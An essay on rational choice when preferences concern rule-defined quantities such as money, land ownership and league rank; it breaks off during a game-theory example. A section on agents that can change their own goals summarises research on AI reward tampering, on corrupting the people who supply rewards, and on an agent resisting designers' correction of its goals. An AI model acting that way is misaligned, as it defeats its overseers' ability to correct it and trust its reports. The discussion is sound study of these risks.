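# Rational choice when preferences refer to money, ownership or rank

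## Quantities that exist because of rules

A rule-defined quantity is an amount or position that depends on both physical facts and the social rules for counting them. Examples include a bank balance, a landholding and a place in a league table. People work and take risks for these quantities, and sums of money are the standard example in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses. But the rules can change, sometimes by a vote of the people who want the quantity, and it is then unclear what someone who wanted "more" of it had wanted.

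### Three examples

Physically, a bank balance is a record in a bank's computers. McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), in *Money in the modern economy*, an introduction from the Bank of England, describe it as an IOU, meaning that the bank owes its customer the recorded sum. When the customer pays a shop by debit card, the banks lower the sum they owe the customer and raise the sum they owe the shop. Without rules under which the record counts as a debt and people accept transfers of that debt as payment, it would be only a pattern of electric charge. The rules can also change the number. When Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026, its banks automatically converted all accounts in the old currency, the lev. At the official rate of 1.95583 lev to the euro (European Central Bank, *Bulgaria joins the euro area*), a balance of 1,000 lev became 511.29 euros overnight, although its holder had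 neither earned nor spent anything.

Ownership of land also depends on rules. The European Court of Human Rights' *J.A. Pye (Oxford) Ltd v. the United Kingdom* (2007) concerns 23 hectares of farmland in Berkshire that belonged to a company, J.A. Pye. The neighbours, Mr and Mrs Graham, grazed animals there under an agreement that ran out at the end of 1983. The company refused a new one because it hoped to build on the land. The Grahams wrote several times offering to renew, got no reply, and from September 1984 went on farming without an agreement. Under the law of the time, an owner who let twelve years of such occupation go by lost the right to sue for the land and then held it in trust for the occupier. So in 1996 the Grahams gained land that the British government valued at £785,000, though their use of it had not changed.

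Parliament has since changed that rule. As HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 4* explains, twelve years' occupation of registered land no longer affects the owner's title by itself. The occupier may apply for registration after ten years, but the registry then notifies the owner, and an owner who objects will win except in a few special situations, such as a reasonable mistake about a boundary. An owner who wins but leaves the occupier in place for two more years can still lose the land. If the new rule had applied to the Grahams, the company would very probably have kept the land despite the same years of grazing, provided that it objected when notified.

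The example of league position comes from English football. The pandemic stopped League One, the third tier, in March 2020, when some clubs had played more games than others. On 9 June the 71 clubs of the English Football League voted to rank clubs by points per game instead of total points in any season cut short (EFL 2020). Clubs in third to sixth place qualified for the promotion play-offs.

| Club | Games | Points | Place by total points | Points per game | Place by points per game |
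|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wycombe | 34 | 59 | 8 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Oxford | 35 | 60 | 3 | 1.71 | 4 |
| Portsmouth | 35 | 60 | 4 | 1.71 | 5 |
| Fleetwood | 35 | 60 | 5 | 1.71 | 6 |
| Peterborough | 35 | 59 | 6 | 1.69 | 7 |
| Sunderland | 36 | 59 | 7 | 1.64 | 8 |

Goal difference separates clubs that are level on points. Wycombe had as many points as Peterborough and a much worse goal difference, but had played one game fewer. The BBC reported in *League One & League Two clubs vote to end seasons early* that the new rule lifted Wycombe from eighth to third and put Peterborough out of the play-offs. No matches were played between the old table and the new one. Wycombe went on to win promotion.

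### Notation

Let b stand for the base facts, meaning whatever facts the rules take as input: deposits and payments, years of occupation, match results. Let r stand for the rules, and q for the quantity. Then

q = f(r, b),

where f means "apply the rules r to the facts b". The result may be a number, as with a balance, or something else, such as the name of a field's owner. Philosophers call rules that give things a status in this way constitutive rules.

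The quantity can rise because b changes or because r changes, and often both change together. Suppose a Bulgarian with 1,000 lev in the bank received wages of 500 lev on the last day of 2025. The wages changed b and raised the balance from 1,000 to 1,500. The conversion to euros the next day changed r and reduced the figure to 766.94. The figure ended 233.06 lower than it began, although the account holder was better off. How much of the change is due to each cause depends on the order of events. If the same wages had arrived a day later, the conversion would have reduced the figure from 1,000 to 511.29, and the wages would have added 255.65 instead of 500, giving the same final figure.

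Base facts are rarely purely physical. A wage payment is a transfer of money, and a goal counts as a goal only under the laws of football, so the output of one rule is often the input of another. Rules also determine which facts matter. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, made this point about land in a 1998 paper that the European Court of Human Rights quotes. Title to unregistered land ultimately rests on possession, while the owner of registered land is the owner because of the entry in the register.

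### Choosing under uncertainty

The standard theory of rational choice describes a decision with three kinds of thing. Acts are what the agent can do. States are features of the world that the agent does not control and may be unsure about. Outcomes are what results from an act in a given state. The agent gives each state a probability, which measures how confident they are that it holds, and each outcome a utility, a number that measures how strongly they prefer it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability:

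EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

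Utility is different from money. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli pointed out that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper may not. Both men face the same sums, so each should average the utilities of the outcomes rather than the sums themselves. Even if the rules never change, a bank balance is therefore at most one part of what determines an outcome's value.

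People want some things for their own sake (a final want) and others only for what they bring (an instrumental want). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* treats the corresponding distinction between kinds of value. In some prisoner-of-war camps during the Second World War, cigarettes served as money, and McLeay and colleagues note that even non-smokers would have traded for them. A non-smoker's want for cigarettes was purely instrumental, while a smoker could have had both kinds of want. In rational choice theory, outcomes are the objects of final wants. If someone wants money only for food and shelter, a full description of the outcome includes the food and shelter but not the money. Some wants for money, land or rank may be final, however. A farmer may want to own a particular field, and a supporter may want a club to finish third, whatever else comes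 of it.

### What holds the rules in place

Many social rules last because each person has reason to follow them while others do. Economists call this an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. The usual example is which side of the road people drive on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) presents it through a game from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), in which two players each choose A or B and receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Let A be driving on the left and B driving on the right. If both drive on the left, a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither has reason to switch. The same is true if both drive on the right. If they drive on different sides, each gets 0 and either could gain by switching, so that pattern is not an equilibrium.

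The payoffs do not favour driving on the left over driving on the right. Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967 and on the right from then on. The FIA's *Motormännens Riksförbund (M) celebrates 50 years of driving on the right* describes the anniversary celebrations of the change. A Swede who changed sides alone on 2 September would have met oncoming traffic, as would one who still drove on the left a day later.

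Money depends on rules in a similar way, through people's acceptance of it. The Bank of England stopped exchanging its notes for gold in 1931, and since then holders can claim only other notes in return. McLeay and colleagues compare trust in notes to the custom of driving on the left, since people accept them because they expect others to. They also point out that the comparison is imperfect, because the state supports the custom by accepting its own currency for taxes and keeping inflation low. Aristotle wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), that money exists by law and that "it is in our power to change it and make it useless". Acceptance can also decline while an account balance stays the same. Someone who put away 1,000 German marks in 1918 and left them untouched still had 1,000 marks in early 1923. But prices in marks doubled 38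 times in the five years after the First World War, and some Germans turned to foreign currencies for buying and selling.

Ownership depends on rules about who may do what. David Hume traced it to a convention of leaving people in peaceful possession of what they have acquired. This convention gives an owner exclusive rights to use a thing or dispose of it, but different people can hold different rights over the same thing. Between 1984 and 1996 the Grahams used the Berkshire land while Pye kept the right to recover it in court. In 1996 Pye lost that right but stayed on the register as proprietor. The 2002 Act then gave registered owners a new right to be told of an occupier's claim and oppose it. How much land Pye owned in 1997 depends on which of these rights one means by ownership.

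A club's rank is one plus the number of clubs with a better score, so b has to include the results of the whole division. Peterborough could have lost sixth place because of a rival's late goal, but in fact lost it because of a rule about averages. A club can move up a place only if another moves down, whereas everyone in a country can grow richer at once.

### The problem

To apply expected utility theory, someone must first decide which differences make two outcomes distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses this in connection with the theory's best-known version, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage's outcomes have to be specific in every way that matters to the agent. If lemonade is better on hot days, "I drink lemonade" is too coarse an outcome, and the agent needs "I drink lemonade in hot weather" instead. The entry's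 example is a drink, but someone applying the theory to a currency must likewise decide whether "100 crowns" under new rules is the same outcome as "100 crowns" under the old ones.

The answer can reverse a choice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government will replace its crown with a new crown, multiplying every balance, debt and price by ten. Someone can choose either 100 crowns in a bank account today or a prize next year of 400 of whatever the country then calls crowns. The prize would stay at 400 even if the currency changed. For simplicity, let utility equal the amount.

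- If the outcome is the figure, the account is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550 and the prize is worth 400, so the account is better.
- If the outcome is the amount in today's crowns, the account is worth 100 and the prize is worth 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 40 = 220, so the prize is better.

Both calculations apply the formula correctly. Most people would trust the second, since 400 new crowns buy only what 40 old ones did, but that judgement depends on a view about why people want crowns, which the formula does not include. Sometimes there is also no conversion factor. For example, no multiplier turns third place on points per game into a place on total points, and a Wycombe supporter who had hoped all season for a top-six finish may never have considered which table they meant.

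Decision theorists disagree about how much the theory can help here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory reports the worry that almost any pattern of choice becomes rational if one describes the outcomes finely enough. Some philosophers respond by limiting the differences that an agent may reasonably care about. Others accept the worry and treat the theory as a way of organising a person's beliefs and desires, which cannot show that any of them are wrong. Neither response settles whether a change of rule makes a new outcome, because the first group still has to argue for its limits and the second accepts whatever distinctions the agent draws.

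Writing the rule into the outcome creates its own problem. Savage's proof requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. If one outcome is "100 crowns under the new rules" and one state is "the old rules still hold", the agent must rank an act that produces that outcome in that state, which is a contradiction. The encyclopedia entry describes the same problem with an act that produces the outcome "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day.

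Agents sometimes have partial control over r. Savage's states are by definition outside the agent's control, as the changeover to the euro was for a saver in Sofia, who could only predict it and prepare for it. The football clubs could influence which rule held, because they were voting on how to count results they already had, and they knew the table when they voted. A rival theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, allows the probability of a state to depend on the act, so it can represent an agent whose vote makes a new rule more likely. A club casting such a vote must still know whether it wants a high place under the present rule or under the one it is helping to bring in.

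## Three ways to read a preference for more money

A club that wants a high place may want it under the present rule, under the next one, or only for what it leads to. A preference for more of any rule-defined quantity can be read in the same three ways. Let r₀ be today's rules and r the rules in force when the quantity is counted. On the fixed-rule reading, the agent values the quantity as measured under r₀, even if r₀ has lapsed by then. On the rule-in-force reading, the agent values it as measured under r. On the derived reading, the agent values it only for what it makes available, such as goods, the use of land or a place in the play-offs. The division and its names are new here, though philosophers of language have long distinguished wants that resemble the first two readings.

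In symbols, the expected utility of an act is:

- Fixed-rule: EU(act) = Σ P(r, b | act) × u(f(r₀, b))
- Rule-in-force: EU(act) = Σ P(r, b | act) × u(f(r, b))
- Derived: EU(act) = Σ P(r, b | act) × v(best bundle in G(r, b))

Each sum runs over every combination of rules r and base facts b that the agent thinks possible, and P(r, b | act) is the probability of that combination given the act. G(r, b) is the set of bundles of goods or other benefits that the agent could get with the quantity, and v is the utility of a bundle. The fixed-rule and rule-in-force formulas differ only in one subscript. In the derived formula, the quantity affects utility only by enlarging or shrinking G.

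Suppose an agent has 100 notes and a basket of goods costs one note. There are four options:

- A: earn 10 more notes.
- B: pay 5 notes for a law that multiplies all balances and prices by ten.
- C: pay 5 notes for a law that makes everyone count the agent's own notes double, while prices stay the same.
- D: end up with 200 notes that nobody accepts any longer.

For simplicity, let utility equal the number of notes or, on the derived reading, the number of baskets the agent can buy.

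| Option | Fixed-rule | Rule-in-force | Derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: earn 10 notes | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| B: multiply all balances and prices by ten | 95 | 950 | 95 |
| C: double the agent's own notes | 95 | 190 | 190 |
| D: hold 200 notes that nobody accepts | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The three readings give different rankings. On the fixed-rule reading, B and C only lose the agent five notes, so D comes first, then A, with B and C tied for last. The rule-in-force ranking is B, C, A, D. The derived ranking is C, A, B, D, because C is the only change of rule that lets the agent buy more. This advantage depends on other people's notes not counting double as well. If everyone's did, prices would probably double too, and C would be worth little more than B.

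The value of 200 for option D depends on which things we treat as rules and which as facts. It assumes that today's rules, r₀, define money as notes of a certain print, so 200 abandoned notes still count as 200. If r₀ instead defines money as whatever people accept, then acceptance is a base fact, and the abandoned notes count as 0 even under r₀.

Redenomination alone does not distinguish the fixed-rule reading from the derived one. In the earlier choice between a bank account and a prize of 400 crowns, the calculation that favoured the account used the rule-in-force reading, while the calculation that favoured the prize is consistent with both other readings. The fixed rule r₀ also sometimes gives no answer. For example, the rules for the lev did not cover euros, so a Bulgarian saver on the fixed-rule reading needs a conversion rate, or something like Peter de Blanc's method for translating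 a goal between world models, to compare the new balance in euros with the old one in leva.

The readings also give different reasons for trying to change a rule. On the fixed-rule reading, a rule change has value only if it affects the base facts. Wycombe, for example, would have stayed eighth on total points however the clubs voted. On the rule-in-force reading, any change that raises the count is worth some effort, which is one reason contestants may work on the scoring rules as well as on the contest. On the derived reading, Wycombe's gain was the play-off place, and the club would have gained just as much if the league had kept the old table and invited it anyway.

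### Paying for a larger figure

Someone could exploit an agent who follows the rule-in-force reading. Suppose a seller offers option B for x notes, and the only alternative is to do nothing. After paying, the agent has 100 − x notes, which count as 10 × (100 − x) under the new law. This is more than 100 whenever x is below 90, so the agent would pay almost 90 of their 100 notes. At a price of 90, they would have ten notes left, which would count as 100. A basket would then cost ten notes as counted under the new law, so the agent could buy ten baskets instead of a hundred. The seller would have gained the purchasing power of the other 90 notes.

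The seller could then repeat the offer. If the first change costs 80 of the agent's 100 notes, the remaining 20 become 200, which can buy 20 baskets. If a second tenfold change costs 160 of those notes, the remaining 40 become 400. A basket now costs 100 notes, so the agent can buy four. Each change has doubled the agent's number of notes and cut their purchasing power by four fifths.

An agent on the fixed-rule reading is vulnerable to a different trade. They would swap 100 good notes for 101 that nobody accepts, and could then buy nothing. An agent on the derived reading would refuse both trades, which is unsurprising because the argument measures losses in baskets and this agent values baskets.

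The money pump, the best-known exploitation argument in decision theory, avoids this weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory explains how people with circular preferences can be led through a series of trades, each acceptable to them, until they hold what they started with minus a fee, which is a loss by their own standards. The buyer of option B has no such loss, because they wanted a higher figure and got one. Their preferences are not circular either, since they rank every outcome by its number.

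Followers of David Hume would therefore say that this buyer has made no mistake, provided they want the number for its own sake. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, calls the general position moderate Humeanism. On this view, no preference is irrational on its own, and reason requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with each other. Hume thought that even someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger need not be going against reason, and that preference is stranger than giving up 90 baskets for an extra zero.

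Hume allowed that a desire can be unreasonable only when it rests on a false judgement, and even then the fault lies in the judgement. This distinguishes two people who both pay 80 notes for option B. One has not realised that prices will rise as well and expects to buy more with 200 notes than with 100. That person has a derived want and a false belief, and would withdraw the offer on learning about the prices. The other knows about the prices and pays anyway, so a Humean has no false judgement to correct.

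Someone who wants the figure for its own sake must also say which figure they mean. If a crown divides into a hundred cents, a balance of 100 crowns is also a balance of 10,000 cents, and the agent can have the larger number for nothing by reading the statement in cents. They may reply that only the official unit counts. That makes the preference consistent, and option B is then worth the price to them. But they now want a large number in an official unit, and few savers would recognise this as their reason for saving.

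### Which outcomes may count as different

The Humean reply relies on consistency to rule out some preferences. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that consistency can do this only if rationality also limits which outcomes a person may treat as different.

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Maurice explains that sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, though not if he could have gone to Rome. If home with cowardice and home without it count as different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular. From best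 to worst, he ranks home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

Someone could use the same technique to excuse confusion about money. Suppose they compare two changes of rule by the number of notes they will end up with, but compare a change of rule with a wage by what they will be able to buy. In the table above, they prefer B to C (950 notes against 190), C to A (190 baskets against 110) and A to B (110 baskets against 95). These preferences form a cycle, which makes them vulnerable to a money pump. If they were entitled to A, they would swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a fee to swap B for A. They could defend themselves as Maurice did, by claiming "B when the alternative is C" and "B when the alternative is A" are different outcomes. Their ranking, from best to worst, would then be B-against-C, C, A, B-against-A, which is transitive.

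Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows that this method can remove any cycle of preferences. If people may always split an outcome according to what it competes with, transitivity becomes an empty requirement because nobody can violate it. Broome concluded that a Humean who permits every such split has also given up on consistency, and that one who forbids some of them is no longer a Humean.

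Broome stated the limit in two ways. Under the principle of individuation, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the requirement of indifference, a person may list them separately but must rank them equally unless such a difference exists. Filipović notes that the two have much the same effect. Cowardice may give Maurice a good reason to distinguish one evening at home from another. The person with circular preferences has no such reason to distinguish B when the alternative is A from B when the alternative is C, because B brings the same notes and the same prices in both cases, so the preferences are still circular.

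Broome's limit could also apply to the buyer of option B, whose preferences were never circular. Someone with 950 notes when a basket costs ten can buy exactly what someone with 95 notes can buy when it costs one. If purchasing power is the only rational ground for preferring one sum to another, the requirement of indifference rules out preferring the 950. The argument then no longer depends on exploitation, but it does depend on a claim about what money is good for. A similar claim about league places would be harder to defend, because a supporter could reasonably treat third place under a rule the clubs chose in June as a different achievement from third place under the rule they played by.

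Filipović raises a general version of this difficulty. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly is enough to make staying at home after refusing a different outcome from simply staying at home. If it is, other feelings may be enough too. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb who cares only about returns, but who hates Fiat shares when they are offered beside Volkswagen's and likes them when they are offered beside Renault's. To distinguish the outcomes for Maurice but not for Herb, Broome needs a theory of which reasons are good ones, and consistency requirements cannot provide one.

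James Dreier tried to defend the Humean without such a theory. His test is whether a person has the further preferences that their new description commits them to, including some they could never act on. Maurice must prefer home-when-Rome-was-the-alternative to mountaineering, although nobody can offer him that choice, since mountaineering would then be the alternative. The person with circular preferences about notes must likewise prefer B-against-C to A. Someone who had overlooked the circle would lack that preference and fail the test. Filipović objects that Herb could easily pass it, because his feelings do depend on the pairing. Mamou objects that reasonable people could fail it. Someone might have Maurice's circular preferences because, for example, she feels homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home, and she need not have the further preference that the test requires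 of Maurice.

Mamou would use decision theory to assess preferences only under a given description of the outcomes, one assumed to include everything relevant to the agent. A separate theory would determine whether that description is acceptable. Filipović replies that this does not solve the problem. If the agent's interests alone decide what is relevant, Herb's pairings are relevant to him and his circle disappears. If something else decides, the separate theory determines whether his preferences are circular. Filipović suggests giving up finer descriptions and accepting that requirements such as transitivity hold in only some areas of choice. On that view, someone might have to avoid circular preferences when trading currencies but be free to have them when choosing how to spend a weekend.

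Philip Pettit's account, which Mamou also discusses, comes closest to the three readings. Pettit holds that people are moved by the properties of a prospect rather than by the prospect itself. A man may want to go to the cinema because he likes films, and also not want to go because it would disappoint his mother. Option B likewise leaves the agent with 95 notes as today's rules count them, a balance of 950, and enough money for 95 baskets. Each reading treats one of these properties as the one that moves the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a formal framework by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that likewise derives preferences from the properties an agent perceives in each option. The framework can also include explicit limits on which properties are legitimate reasons, but choosing those limits takes a further argument.

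### Jeffrey's theory

In Richard Jeffrey's theory, agents have preferences between propositions, which are true or false depending on how the world is. "The currency changes", "I vote for the change" and "I have 1,000 crowns" are all propositions. An act is just a proposition that the agent can choose to make true. Agents have to rank only the propositions that they consider possible, so they don't have to rank the contradictory acts that cause trouble for Savage's theory.

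How desirable a proposition is depends on the ways in which it could come true. If p₁, p₂ and so on are mutually exclusive ways for p to be true that together cover every case, then

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

Suppose someone has 100 crowns, enough to buy 100 baskets, and let p be "I have 1,000 crowns next year". They see two ways this could happen. The government could multiply all balances and prices by ten, so that their 1,000 crowns would still buy 100 baskets, or they could inherit 900 crowns and be able to buy 1,000 baskets. Given p, they assign probability 0.9 to redenomination and 0.1 to inheritance. On the derived reading, the desirability of p is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190 baskets. The fixed-rule reading also gives 190, but in today's crowns. On the rule-in-force reading, p is worth 1,000 because both ways are worth 1,000.

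The formula also covers acts that influence the rules. Leaving the inheritance aside, suppose the same person can raise the probability of redenomination from 0.5 to 0.6 by voting for it. On the rule-in-force reading, voting for it is worth 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 100 = 640, and abstaining is worth 550. On the derived reading, both are worth 100, so the person is indifferent between them.

Jeffrey's theory therefore determines how a preference for "1,000 crowns" should depend on beliefs about the rules once the agent has valued each way of having the crowns, but it does not supply those values. Its main requirement on preference, averaging, is that if two propositions cannot both be true, the agent must not rank the proposition that one or the other is true above both or below both. The result of 190 satisfies averaging because it lies between 100 and 1,000. The result of 1,000 also satisfies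 it because both ways of having the crowns then have that value.

In Jeffrey's theory, the agent need not reach a final description, because each way pᵢ that a proposition can be true can itself be an uncertain prospect. Savage, by contrast, separates ultimate outcomes from everything else. "I have 1,000 crowns after a redenomination" divides into cases in which shops accept the new notes and cases in which they do not, and each of these divides further. An agent can work with the coarse proposition as long as the probabilities of these cases stay much the same. A change in the rules can alter the proposition's value by changing those probabilities, even if the agent still cares about the same things.

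An agent's choices may not reveal which reading is correct. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem for Jeffrey's theory. It gives conditions under which an agent's preferences fit some assignment of probabilities and desirabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assignments can fit the same preferences even though they disagree about which of two propositions is more probable. Some philosophers accept this because they see no reason why preferences alone should fix a person's beliefs. Others add requirements on belief, which can leave only one assignment that fits.

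### What a want is a want for

Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, but people express wants in sentences, and a sentence such as "I want 1,000 crowns next year" can express more than one proposition. Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) illustrates a similar ambiguity with "I want a sloop" (a kind of sailing boat). There may be a particular sloop that the speaker wants, which Quine called a relational want. Or the speaker may want only to have some sloop or other, as "mere relief from slooplessness", which he called a notional want. Philosophers now more often speak of *de re* desires, which are about a particular thing, and *de dicto* desires, which are about whatever fits a description. They do not all define the distinction in the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* separates three versions of it.

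A coin collector may have a *de re* desire for a particular coin. Savers rarely want particular notes, so both the fixed-rule and the rule-in-force readings are *de dicto*. The two readings differ in when the description has to apply.

Graff (2003), in *Desires, Scope and Tense*, considers the role of time using the sentence "Harry wants to meet the mayor of Kenai" (a town in Alaska). Harry may want to meet a particular person, who happens to be the mayor. He may want to meet the current mayor, whoever that is. Or he may want to meet whoever is mayor when they meet. If Kenai elects a new mayor first, the last two desires require him to meet different people. Graff represents this difference by placing "the mayor of Kenai" either outside or inside the part of the desire that concerns the future.

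The fixed-rule reading is like wanting to meet the current mayor, whoever that is. The agent wants things that will exist next year, specified by a description that applies now. The agent need not know what today's rules are. For example, a supporter can want a top-six finish "under this season's rules" without knowing how the league separates clubs that are level on points. The rule-in-force reading is like wanting to meet whoever is mayor at the time. Graff discusses neither money nor rules, but the comparison shows that the same two readings also arise elsewhere.

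Graff doubted that this analysis is correct, and noted that "to meet" has no tense, so it is unclear which part of the sentence would refer to the future. Even if these doubts about grammar are justified, Harry can have any of the three desires, and an election would show which one he has.

The derived reading corresponds to the further question of why Harry wants the meeting. If he needs a permit signed and the power to sign passes to the town clerk, he no longer has a reason to see any mayor. "Harry wants to meet the mayor" was true, yet meeting the mayor would not get him the signed permit. *Specifying Desires* (2012) argues that such reports are common. It can be true that Fiona wants to catch a fish even though a poisoned minnow would not satisfy her, because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal. In the same way, "she wants more money" can be true of someone whom option D would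 not satisfy at all. The sentence omits the condition that people must still accept the notes, because nobody needs to mention it in ordinary conversation.

### Agents that can change their own goals

Computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which an agent can alter its own utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug, the agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. Whether it will do so depends on how it evaluates the future.

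In their model, time runs in steps. At each step t the agent acts, receives an observation, and may choose the utility function it will have next. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Let hₖ be the history of actions and observations up to step k, and let uₖ be the utility function the agent has at step k. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing an action at step t:

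- Hedonistic: the expected value of Σ γ^(k−t) × uₖ₊₁(hₖ), which scores each later history by the utility function in place at that later time.
- Ignorant: the expected value of Σ γ^(k−t) × uₜ(hₖ), which scores everything by the present utility function and assumes that the agent's present way of choosing will continue whatever it does to itself.
- Realistic: the same sum as for the ignorant agent, but with a correct prediction of how the agent will choose after any change.

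The paper proves a theorem about each type of agent. It is optimal for the hedonistic agent to switch to a utility function that is always 1, so the chess player would stop caring about chess. Utility is at most 1 at each step, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The switch achieves this maximum whatever else the agent does. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because its calculation leaves out the effect on its later behaviour, so it may damage itself by accident.

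The theorem about the realistic agent is the reassuring one. If the agent starts with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later adopts will choose equally well by its original utility function. A realistic chess player would leave its utility function alone, because a future self that scored 1 whatever happened would win fewer games. The agent may still modify itself, for instance by rewriting its program to run faster. The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities do not depend on the record of its modifications, and it covers only the histories the agent actually goes through. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that such an agent does well by its original utility function, since that is what it maximises.

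Under the rule-in-force reading, an agent judges later situations by the standard that holds then, as the hedonistic agent does, and so has reason to give something up for a more generous standard. Under the fixed-rule reading, it uses today's standard throughout, as the realistic agent does. The parallel is limited because the agent's utility function changes in the chess example but not in option B. Someone who wants the largest possible official balance has the same utility function before and after the redenomination, and only the rule that determines the balance changes. An agent could therefore be realistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, refuse every offer to alter its goals, and still pay 80 of its 100 notes for an extra zero.

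Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote to the chess example. Their theorem does not show that the agent will refrain from altering the chess program so that it reports a high reward without a win. Such tampering would leave the agent's utility function intact, but the information going into it would no longer mean what the designers intended. This is closer to a change of rule than self-modification is. It still differs from a change of rule because the tampered program falsely reports a win, while a redenominated balance correctly states what the account holds.

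Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers a case in which the standard lies outside the agent. An AI system that learns its goals from what people value could raise its score by changing the people. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator, and proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. The fixed-rule formula f(r₀, b) similarly takes its facts from the future and its standard from today. It also has a similar drawback. A permanently fixed perspective would prevent an AI system from adapting as human values evolve, a possibility Hibbard also discusses, just as a saver who counts only in today's currency cannot recognise a better one.

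Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake, because the correction would make its future self work towards something else. The fixed-rule agent, by contrast, will still want notes as today's rules count them after the monetary rules change, so it has reason to oppose the reform only if the reform makes those notes harder to get.

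## Can words like "money" and "property" be removed from a preference?

The three readings differ on what a word such as "money" or "property" refers to once the rules have changed. An agent might avoid the problem by saying what they want without using the word. Instead of saying they want property, they might say they want to plough a certain field and have everyone else keep off it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a translation leaves anything out.

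### Searle's account of institutions

The philosopher John Searle developed the best-known theory on which it does. He starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between brute facts and institutional facts. The fact that a banknote is a piece of paper is a brute fact, which would be true whatever anyone thought about it, while the fact that it is worth twenty dollars is an institutional fact.

Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, explains that people can give objects functions that the objects could not perform through their physical structure alone. A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but a twenty-dollar bill pays for things only because people collectively accept that it has the status of money. Searle calls a function that depends on an accepted status a status function. Constitutive rules, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C", assign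 these functions. In one of his examples, a bill issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C).

A status brings what Searle calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions. These give people reasons to act that do not depend on their desires. Searle gives the example of an article he had promised a journal editor. He had a reason to write it even if he did not want to and had nothing to gain. Recognising an obligation like this can produce a desire to meet it, whereas the reason to drink a beer comes from already wanting one.

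Searle contrasts constitutive rules with regulative rules, which govern something people could do anyway. People could drive without a rule about which side of the road to use. The rules of chess are constitutive, because without them people could push pieces of wood around a board but could not checkmate anyone.

In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), John Rawls had drawn a similar distinction between rules that summarise past experience and rules that define a practice. Morin (2011), in *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules*, discusses it as a forerunner of Searle's. "Take an umbrella when the sky is dark" would be a summary rule, since each walker could reach the same decision without it. But nobody could break a promise if there were no practice of promising. Rawls wrote that the practice is "logically prior to particular cases". If he was right, wanting to checkmate an opponent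 or own a field also presupposes a practice, and describing the want without the practice seems to leave out part of what the person wants.

Morin objects that every rule makes some actions possible. Without the rule about driving on the right, nobody could commit an offence by driving on the left. That rule also fits Searle's formula for constitutive rules, since driving on the left counts as an offence in the United States. An instruction about how to move a knight, in turn, fits the form of a regulative rule. Morin concludes that the distinction between constitutive and regulative rules is really between descriptions of actions that mention a rule and descriptions that do not. This leaves open whether a description that mentions a status can always be replaced by one that does not.

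### The property game

Hindriks and Guala (2015), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, try to show that words like "money" and "property" can be removed from a preference. They begin with a game in which two people want to use the same piece of land. Each chooses to use it (U) or not to use it (NU). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | U | NU |
|---|---|---|
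| **U** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **NU** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both people use the land, they fight and get nothing. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. If neither does, each gets 1. There are two equilibria in which one person uses the land and the other gives way, but the players are identical, so neither has more reason than the other to give way.

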